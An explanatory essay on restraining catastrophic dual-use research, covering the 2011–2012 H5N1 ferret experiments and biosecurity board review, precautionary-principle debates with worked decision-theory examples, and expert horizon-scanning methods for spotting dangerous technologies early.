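# Holding back dual-use research that could cause a catastrophe, and identifying the danger early

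## What makes some research dangerous on a catastrophic scale?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Nuclear physics is the classic example. Others are cryptography, artificial intelligence and the life sciences, where scientists and governments have the most experience of holding work back. Most dual-use research poses no large-scale threat, but a small part of it could kill millions of people through an accident or misuse. That small part became a public controversy in late 2011, when two laboratories reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets.

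### The bird flu experiments

The H5N1 influenza virus had been devastating poultry flocks since the late 1990s and occasionally infecting people. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012, *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*). Nobody had reported sustained spread from one person to another. Influenza researchers disagreed about whether this was possible, and the advice governments received about it was based largely on expert opinion.

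Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether H5N1 flu could adapt to spread among mammals, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used ferrets because flu spreads among ferrets much as it does among humans. Both groups produced a virus that passed between the animals through the air, which showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and that a pandemic was at least biologically possible. That December, three senior NIH officials, Fauci, Nabel and Collins, defended the work in *Dangerous flu virus research a risk worth taking*. They pointed out that seasonal flu kills fewer than 1 percent of the people it infects, while H5N1 had killed most of the few people it had infected. They wanted advance warning if a virus that combined this lethality with easy transmission was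 going to emerge naturally.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Before either journal published, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts, to review both manuscripts. The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. NIH announced this non-binding advice in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) and said that the government was working on a secure way to share the missing details with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, explained on The Diane Rehm Show's *Biomedical Experiments and Public Safety* (2011) that he was worried about both readers with bad intentions and well-meaning ones who might try to work with the virus and have an accident.

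Three months later the board changed its mind. By then the World Health Organization had called a meeting where the two teams presented unpublished data, and had backed full publication, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported. The teams then revised their papers. At the end of March 2012 the board read the new versions, questioned the researchers and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

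NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. They read the revised papers and concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the data gave little immediate help to an attacker. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing which mutations mattered could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. The majority also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information and cooperate less on pandemic preparedness.

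The six dissenters disputed nearly all of this. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses looked just as lethal as the parent strain, so the paper could be directly misused. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve very differently from laboratory ones and existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

Even after the reversal, the majority still thought that both papers raised dual-use concerns, and said that any information that would let someone build a virus both lethal and airborne should not be published. Much of the disagreement was factual, as eighteen experts read the same manuscript and could not agree on how dangerous the virus it described was. The government sided with the majority in April, in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). Kawaoka's paper appeared in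 May and Fouchier's followed.

Almost any finding in biology could help somebody do harm, so the term "dual-use" singles out very little. The board had therefore coined a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The report adds that some people find the low number reassuring, while others take it as a sign that problem papers go unnoticed.

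Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that such changes also happen constantly in nature, and that the phrase entered policy debate only with the ferret experiments. Most of this research is harmless. The argument is about the small part that could make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. Since July 2026, US policy has barred federal funding for a category it labels dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists can arrive at the risky work from an innocent question. In Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who sat on the board, imagines a virus that has just jumped into a new animal species. Health officials want to know whether it could infect other species, perhaps including people, but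 testing that directly in the laboratory would itself mean extending the virus's range.

### Three routes to harm

The ferret experiments could have led to a disaster through an accident, deliberate misuse or the spread of information. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific used a similar division when NIH later commissioned it to study gain-of-function research. It assessed accidents, attacks on the laboratory and misuse of published findings separately, according to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report.

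Laboratory accidents are not rare. The National Academies cite surveys that counted 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, with 168 deaths. Serious harm outside the laboratory has been much rarer, though the United States has no uniform reporting system and nobody knows the full number of lapses. If a virus spreads easily between people, one infected worker may be the first case of an outbreak.

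The standard example of deliberate misuse is the anthrax letters sent to US senators and journalists in 2001. *Dual-use decision making* reports that they infected 22 people and killed five. The toll stayed down because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. An attack with a contagious agent would not be limited in this way, and the attacker might not be able to protect their own side either.

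Research can cause harm through the information it produces, even if nothing physical leaves the laboratory. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Publishing a method increases the number of people who could cause an accident or mount an attack, as Osterholm argued. Non-technical information can also be hazardous. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that such weapons worked and began developing its own.

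Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from looking for a remedy. When some of them later obtained samples, they found that existing antitoxins worked.

The board's first advice was mainly about misuse. By 2015 the debate had largely moved to laboratory safety, as Imperiale and Casadevall observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015). A run of unrelated accidents in US government laboratories had helped bring about a 2014 pause in federal funding for some of this work. The distinction between misuse and accidents matters when choosing restraints, because cutting the details from a paper can help prevent misuse and careless imitation but not a leak from the laboratory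 that did the original experiment.

### How bad, how lasting, how likely

Here, catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. Plenty of alarming research falls short of this. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst outcome of the botulinum work would have been a new weapon of terror, because even state weapons programmes have struggled to spread toxins over large populations. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo once it has begun.

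A harm can be catastrophic without being irreversible. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people. Those deaths were final, but the pandemic ended and the societies it struck recovered. Losing control of information can be irreversible even if no catastrophe results. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full on 3 May 2012 (Devitt, 2012, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*), and after that no government could have taken the details back from everyone who had read them. If losing control of those details was a harm, it was a permanent one, but no H5N1 pandemic has followed. The outcomes that most deserve fear are both catastrophic and irreversible, such as the release of an organism that spreads by itself, does enormous damage and cannot be recalled.

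None of this settles how worried to be, because the size of a possible harm is only half of the matter. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Probability is the chance that it does. Risk combines the two, and in the simplest calculation one multiplies them. Suppose an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that killed 50 million people. Its expected toll would be

0.000001 × 50,000,000 = 50 deaths.

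H5N1 is a grave hazard. It killed 59 percent of the people in Fouchier's count, against about 2.5 percent of those infected in the 1918 flu pandemic, though confirmed cases probably overstate the danger because people with mild infections rarely get tested. But a deadlier virus in a well-run laboratory may pose less risk than a milder one in a careless laboratory. When the hazard is information, the probability of harm depends heavily on who reads it. Lewis and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Similarly, a government programme could do harm with a biological finding that a lone terrorist could not use.

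The multiplication also assumes that somebody knows the probability. The National Academies use "risk" only when the odds can be calculated, and "uncertainty" when the possible outcomes are known but nobody can attach numbers to them. By that standard the board was dealing with uncertainty, because it could describe what it feared quite precisely but had no figure for how likely it was.

### The dilemma of control

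Waiting for better knowledge has a well-known drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still steer it but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could still correct after finding out they were wrong, and keeping several technical options open so that no society came to depend on one.

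In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but far from absolute. Regulators often did well with new technologies whose dangers took a familiar form, such as a known pollutant. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection.

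Parson treats scientific research that might threaten civilisation as a separate case, with the bird flu work as one example. Knowledge is poorest here, because researchers may be disturbing a natural process nobody has disturbed before. But control is unusually strong, because public agencies fund much of the work and can attach conditions or stop it, and the scientists involved often know each other. This control seems a good reason to act at the research stage, though it is weaker evidence that anyone has acted well so far. Parson concedes that when past experiments went ahead without disaster, the assessments beforehand may have been sound, or everyone may have been lucky.

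The ferret experiments fit the dilemma closely. Before the work began, a funder could easily have refused it, but nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, researchers had the answer, and Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta. Collingridge was thinking of technologies that become expensive to change, but published knowledge is a worse case because no amount of money can make it secret again. The board concluded that reviewers should deal with such problems early in the research rather than start with a finished manuscript.

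### Danger that nobody intended

Early review also has a weakness, which a study of mice had exposed ten years earlier. Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile and so control populations that periodically ruin crops. The altered virus, described in a 2001 paper, killed mice, including mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is no threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed around 30 percent of those it infected before vaccination eradicated it. The result raised fears that somebody might use the same approach to make a smallpox virus that could get past the vaccine.

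A reviewer reading the original plan would have seen a pest-control project with a harmless aim. The Congressional Research Service notes that experiments can make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible even when nobody intends it. A check that takes place only at the proposal stage and looks mainly at what the applicants hope to achieve will miss some of these experiments.

It is less clear how many dangerous results advance review will inevitably miss. Another group at the Australian institution where the mousepox experiment was done argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If they were right, a reviewer with the relevant expertise could have warned of the danger in advance, and the failure was in who was consulted. But hindsight makes results look more predictable than they were. People also disagreed about whether the work should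 be published. The Australian government argued for publication because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what they were about to create. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

The National Academies sensibly conclude that researchers can recognise work of concern before it starts or when an odd result appears partway through, and that acting at either point is likely to work better than acting at publication. This requires someone to check for danger at both points and have the authority to stop the work.

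Restraint on research can mean a ban, a pause, a condition on funding or a decision not to publish. Any of these can also block the vaccine, the surveillance method or the pest control that the research was for. We therefore need to know how to restrain the few dangerous projects while the rest of a field's research continues, and how to recognise the danger early enough for restraint to help.

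## When does a possible catastrophe justify holding research back?

Regulators have often waited for proof of harm before acting, sometimes for too long. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, frustration with such cases is one of the main motives for the precautionary principle, a family of rules that let people act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Most of the debate about the principle has concerned pollution, climate change and genetically modified crops. The same reasoning could apply to an experiment that might start a pandemic, but how useful it is there depends heavily on how the principle is worded.

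### Weak and strong versions

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) starts from an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A harm condition specifies what kind of damage counts. A knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence must be that the activity would cause it. The remedy is what people should then do, which can be anything from banning the activity to paying for research on alternatives.

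The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which came out of a 1992 United Nations conference. It bars states from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions still comply, as long as they give some other justification. An agency could have funded the ferret experiments without extra safeguards and still complied by citing the expected benefits.

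The standard strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces the meeting's statement. Under this version, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established how the harm would occur, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

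Taken literally, this covers almost every experiment with a pathogen, and it leaves open what the precaution should be. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size and repairing it afterwards. For a virus laboratory, these might mean refusing the experiment, improving containment, stockpiling a vaccine or preparing to treat the sick. If the harm is irreversible, only the first three are possible.

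Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics see a dilemma in the principle. They regard its strong versions as incoherent and its weak versions as true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

The charge of incoherence is clearest against what Manson called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions on the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The usual reply to Pascal is that there might be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

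In the bird flu work, for example, an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, so the catastrophe principle requires a halt. But a halt might also leave the world unprepared for a natural pandemic that the research would have helped people spot, so the same principle also forbids a halt. Calls to stop research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or genetic engineering face the same problem, because each field might produce the one thing that averts some other disaster. Weakening the principle enough to avoid this contradiction seems to leave it unable to justify stopping anything.

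An obvious fix is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets the minimum. That is correct, but a minimum would still settle some cases. The six dissenters on the biosecurity board doubted that surveillance could use the ferret results. If they were right, there was little evidence that withholding the details would lead to deaths, and some evidence that publishing them might. Turner and Hartzell note, however, that requiring more evidence makes the principle apply less to poorly understood threats, which are the ones it was meant for.

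Another defence is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. On this view, a surgeon deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics to prevent infection can leave out the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because nobody has given a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect. For research restrictions, it would mean ignoring the loss of a vaccine that the research might have produced, which is often the main argument against restriction.

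### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, tried to rescue the precautionary principle by splitting it into two rules, one for irreversible harms and one for catastrophic harms. Under the first, when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. Under the second, when a harm may be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Sunstein gives three reasons for these special precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from enormous losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future, and sometimes nobody can calculate the odds. A companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*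 (2006), includes avian flu among its applications.

Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. "Irreversible" may refer to the loss of something unique or to the loss of flexibility. For research, the loss of flexibility matters more, because a journal can publish a withheld paper later but cannot recall a published one. Delay also causes permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment.

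The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and a simple example shows how to calculate it. Suppose that a line of research is worth 200 units to society if it begins now and 180 if it begins after a two-year delay. If the research is dangerous, going ahead causes a catastrophe that costs 10,000 units. During the delay, scientists study the danger by safe means. They detect a real danger 80 percent of the time, in which case the funder cancels the project and gets nothing, and they never raise a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the danger is real. The expected values are:

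Start now = 200 − 10,000p

Wait = 180(1 − p) + 0.2p(180 − 10,000) = 180 − 2,144p

The first term for waiting covers the ordinary case, in which there was no danger and the research only started late. The second covers the case in which the danger was real but the study missed it.

| Chance of catastrophe | Start now | Wait and study | Cancel for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 199 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 178 | 0 |
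| 0.25% | 175 | 175 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 159 | 0 |
| 10% | −800 | −34 | 0 |

Waiting loses 20 units for certain but gives the funder an 80 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe if one is coming. If p is the probability of catastrophe, waiting and not waiting are equally good when 20 = 7,856p, so p is about 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400. Waiting is clearly better at a probability of 1 percent and clearly worse at 1 in 10,000.

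The option to wait also matters. A government that considered only starting or cancelling would cancel at any probability above 2 percent. But waiting has a positive value up to about 8 percent, so between those figures the government would cancel research that it should only have delayed. The same reasoning supports decision points, where a project stops until someone has reassessed it.

The result depends heavily on what people learn during the delay. If the study detected only 20 percent of real dangers, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were at least about 1 percent. If it detected none, waiting would be 20 units worse than going ahead at every probability. A pause during which nobody studies the danger therefore has no option value, though people might defend it on other grounds. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If the loss were a million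 units instead of 10,000, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 40,000.

The case for waiting is unusually good when research has not begun, because if the threat comes only from an experiment, postponing it keeps everyone safe from that threat in the meantime. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that regulators can sometimes wait for better data before deciding, but that delaying a rule can itself lead to many deaths, as in the coronavirus pandemic. In that case, the threat was already spreading while officials deliberated. The case for waiting is also weaker if the experiment is meant to protect people from something that is already on its way.

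### Choosing by the worst outcome

All of these calculations require a value for p. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only a ranking of the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its weakness with two options, one worth either 7 or 6 and the other worth either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6. This would be sensible only if getting 5 instead of 6 were terrible.

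In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin is reasonable, building on conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. In his main example, as Sunstein recounts it, you can choose an option that brings either $100 or a bullet, or one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second. Gardiner thinks maximin suits decisions like this, where there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could have an unacceptable outcome. The threat must also be realistic, which excludes the fanciful possibilities that undermined the catastrophe principle.

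Dangerous research often meets most of these conditions but fails the one about gains, because people usually want to do it for possible benefits they care a great deal about, such as a vaccine or an early warning. The condition is easier to meet when a safer experiment would answer nearly the same question, since a funder then loses little by refusing the dangerous one. In such cases, Gardiner's argument seems convincing.

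Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, many different rules recommend it, so their agreement is little help in harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule does not capture our intuitions even in the central cases. It proposes a handful of practices from navigation as a better match, and argues that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

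Economists have argued that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin, because it would mean giving up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein replies that this argument assumes a probability, when the problem is that nobody knows it. But he also thinks that a society that always followed maximin would ruin itself. Suppose it faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still serious harms, some of them 90 percent likely, and all of these are expensive to prevent. If the society spends its money on the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to prevent the harms that are very likely to happen.

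Sunstein instead proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly even if they don't know the odds. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which is hard to defend if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. A ban would make far more sense if the possible gain were small and the possible loss ruinous. He adds that regulators should also consider best cases, because a new technology may bring seemingly miraculous benefits.

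The research example shows a further problem with maximin. The worst outcome is 200 − 10,000 = −9,800 if the funder starts now, and −9,820 if the funder waits, because the study may miss the danger and the delay will then have achieved nothing. Cancelling gives zero. Maximin therefore favours cancelling, however small the probability of catastrophe. It also ranks starting now above waiting, even though the study makes disaster much less likely.

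### Matching the precaution to the threat

Gardiner and Sunstein limit when people should guard against the worst case. Steel keeps a broader principle and limits what it can justify. Under his idea of proportionality, the more plausible and severe a threat is, the more aggressive the precaution may be. Others had suggested this vaguely, and Steel makes it more exact with two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires that people prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

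Steel applies the consistency requirement to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle cannot justify a pre-emptive war if every version that would support the war would also count against it because of the harm it might do. A ban on all experiments that could conceivably lead to a pandemic fails in the same way, because the ban could conceivably lead to one too. A narrower rule could pass, such as refusing to fund an experiment when specific scientific evidence suggests that it would create a pandemic virus and no comparable evidence suggests that the refusal would cause a pandemic. Efficiency then favours refusing that one experiment over closing the programme, and favours better containment over refusal if containment gives enough protection.

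This repair seems the most useful for research policy, because it directs attention to the small dangerous part of a field and to the least burdensome restraint that is adequate. It still requires judgement, since several versions of the principle may pass the consistency test in the same case, and people will disagree about how much evidence to require and how much protection is enough.

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued mathematically that even consistent versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other basic requirements of rational choice. Stewart (2025) explains and extends Peterson's two results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

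Peterson's first result concerns the rule that people should always prefer the act less likely to cause a catastrophe, and be indifferent between acts that are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two experiments each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would almost certainly be a severe pandemic in the first and human extinction in the second. The rule implies that people should be indifferent between them. But if everything else is equal, making the worse outcome less likely is surely an improvement, so the first experiment must be better. The rule and this principle cannot both be right, but a defender can avoid the conflict by admitting that some catastrophes are worse than others, which seems a small concession.

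The other result is harder to avoid because it concerns a much more modest rule. If two acts each have a non-negligible chance of leading to equally bad catastrophes, and one chance is sufficiently higher, the rule is that people should choose the act with the lower chance. Peterson showed that this rule is inconsistent with the combination of some standard assumptions about preferences and the idea that a large enough reduction in the chance of catastrophe can exactly make up for a loss of ordinary benefits.

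Defenders of the principle objected to exact compensation. Thomas Boyer-Kassem argued that it puts catastrophes and ordinary outcomes on one scale, which people who believe in precaution may deny exists. Steel argued that any figure for it would be arbitrary. Stewart shows that neither objection saves the rule. His proof does not require exact compensation, nor does it require people to be able to compare every pair of options or say which of any two events is more likely. The contradiction follows if, for even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

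With the assumptions reduced this far, the result is close to common sense. It is contradictory to hold that extra benefits never justify a substantially greater risk of catastrophe and also that they sometimes do. Anyone who supports research on dangerous viruses in the hope of better vaccines has probably accepted that they sometimes do. People can still count a catastrophe as enormously bad, as the example with 10,000 units does, but the result rules out holding that no benefit can outweigh a higher chance of one.

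Stewart also suggests a way to be cautious without a veto, by weighing costs and benefits before applying any special caution. Suppose the experts cannot agree on one probability but can agree on a range. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best under at least one probability in the range, then picks the one with the highest expected value under the probability least favourable to it. Decision theorists call these steps E-admissibility and Γ-maximin. If the experts agree on a single probability, the procedure reduces to choosing the option with the highest expected value.

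### When nobody knows the odds to within a factor of ten

Sunstein thinks that total ignorance of the odds is rare and that regulators can usually give at least rough limits. Sometimes those limits are enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing the exact figure. Similarly, if the experts in the research example above give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from 0.001 to 0.01 percent, starting now is better at every point in the range.

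The disagreement matters when the range includes the break-even point. Suppose the experts can say only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 1 percent. Starting now is best at 0.1 percent, waiting is best at 1 percent, and cancelling is never best. Stewart's procedure therefore discards cancelling and compares the other two at 1 percent, where waiting is better by 159 to 100.

Less cautious methods also favor waiting. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If the funder waits and the chance is really 0.1 percent, the shortfall is about 12 units. If the funder starts now and the chance is really 1 percent, it is about 59. Another method is to average over the range. Treating every value between 0.1 and 1 percent as equally likely gives an average of 0.55 percent, and spreading belief evenly on a logarithmic scale gives 0.39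 percent. Sunstein rightly calls such assumptions arbitrary, but both averages are above the break-even point, so both favor waiting.

The methods disagree when the range is higher. If it runs from 1 to 10 percent, waiting always beats starting now, but cancelling beats waiting above 8.4 percent. Stewart's procedure would have the funder cancel, because waiting has an expected value of −34 at 10 percent. Minimax regret still favours waiting, because cancelling would give up 159 units if the true figure were 1 percent. Awkwardly, Stewart's procedure would switch from cancelling to waiting if the experts lowered the top of their range from 10 percent to 8, even if nothing else changed in anyone's views.

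There is also a case for extra caution when the odds are known. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even when they agree on the probabilities and the values. For example, a student might choose between law school, with a 99 percent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10 percent chance of a career worth 10, where failure at either is worth nothing. Law school has an expected value of 0.99 and music school 1, so music school is slightly better by that measure. A cautious person might square the probability of success before multiplying, which gives law school 0.98 and music school only 0.1. The good outcome still counts, but it has to be much better to make up for the risk.

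If a funder in the research example weighted outcomes this way, the break-even would fall from about 0.25 percent to about 0.13 percent. Buchak argues that people who decide for others without knowing those others' attitudes to risk should use the most cautious weighting a reasonable person could hold. She writes about climate policy and future generations, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to a pandemic, which would reach billions of people who never agreed to the experiment. Her later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this kind of caution as a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds.

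Even a heavy weighting has a modest effect compared with disagreements about probability. Squaring the probabilities moved the break-even by a factor of two, while experts may differ over a real experiment by a factor of a thousand or more. Cautious rules then depend almost entirely on the highest estimate, and anyone who wants to stop a project has an incentive to propose a high one. So Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is needed here too. Anyone who puts the chance at 1 percent has to show why that is credible for the experiment in question, and so does anyone who puts it at 1 in 10 million.

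## Can foresight methods find dangerous technologies before they exist?

Somebody has to notice a danger before anyone can estimate its probability. Engineers can test an existing technology or study its accidents. If the technology does not exist yet, people can only work out what its properties would lead to and ask experts what they expect. Researchers have tried both, and asking experts now has some track record.

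### Warning signs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom described four ways this could happen. A technology might be so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people could devastate the world, as they could if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. It might give powerful states both the means to cause devastation and a strong reason to strike first. It might give many people a reason to do things that each cause slight damage but add up to a catastrophe, as in an extreme version of global warming. Or it might carry a hidden danger, so that its inventors cause the disaster by accident.

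Research reviewers can do most about the easy weapon and the hidden danger, because both depend largely on what the technology can do. The other two depend on what states and populations have reason to do with it, which reviewers can learn little about from an experimental plan.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, based mainly at Cambridge, proposed another scheme in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). For any scenario, they ask which critical system would fail (the human body, for example, or the food supply), how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. Harm can spread through the air and oceans, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves. Many frightening things are not global threats because they have no such way to spread. A deadly poison, for example, causes only a local disaster unless something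 carries it around the world.

The most important warning sign is probably self-replication. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) point out in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* that engineered organisms may be more hazardous and less predictable than chemicals, partly because they copy themselves. Unlike a chemical spill, which becomes more dilute as it spreads, an organism can keep multiplying. Most organisms are eventually held back by predators, viruses, immune systems or a shortage of food, so someone looking for dangerous technologies also asks whether any of these would stop a new organism. If not, people would need a countermeasure such as a drug or vaccine. The altered mousepox virus and the supposed new botulinum toxin both caused alarm because existing countermeasures seemed to fail against them.

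Falling cost and skill requirements are another kind of warning sign, because they increase the number of people who could do harm. Kohler (2021), in *Strategic Foresight*, recommends tracking the prices of components. The sensors that measure a drone's rotation cost about $10,000 each in the 1990s and now cost less than $1, because smartphone makers needed them too. Someone who followed only the aircraft industry could easily have missed this. In biology, "cloud labs" may bring a similar change. These companies use robots to run experiments for remote customers, who can do advanced work without building a laboratory. The company may never ask what the experiment is for.

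None of these signs proves much by itself. Baker's yeast copies itself, costs almost nothing and requires no skill, but people don't consider it dangerous. A combination is more worrying, especially if the organism would also survive in the wild and nobody could remove it. Searching by property can also catch things that do not have a name yet. Wintle and colleagues note that official controls rely on lists of named pathogens, although the danger comes from what an organism can do. For instance, most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but US officials had to rewrite their rules to cover a few that produce toxins.

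### How a horizon scan works

The warning signs help only if someone has already thought of the technology. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of important developments. Many scans use some version of the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the original procedure, as described by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, experts answer a set of questions separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. In a newer version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants can argue face to face, but their scores stay secret and they don't have to agree.

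In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) used the IDEA protocol with 38 participants, who each submitted two to five issues they considered novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues. People in scans like this search by reading papers and reports, going to conferences and asking colleagues, which is slow and exposes the search to their biases. But Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, point out that people can find unpublished work, and topics that a computer would miss because nobody knows which keyword to search for.

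The participants then privately gave every issue a different score between 0 and 1,000, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − that participant's average score) ÷ standard deviation of that participant's scores

Suppose one participant's scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 200, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 100. An 800 from the first and a 400 from the second both have a z-score of 1. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the 41 issues with the highest averages.

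At least two participants then researched each remaining issue as its "cynics". In October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed the issue could not speak until at least three others had. Everyone then scored the issue again in secret, and the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores made the final list.

The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates, because most forecasting methods are bad at identifying unlikely events with large effects. They asked two participants to propose more speculative issues at the start, and another two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final list, a much higher success rate than the other proposals had. This suggests that experts take speculative ideas seriously but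 may not propose them unless asked.

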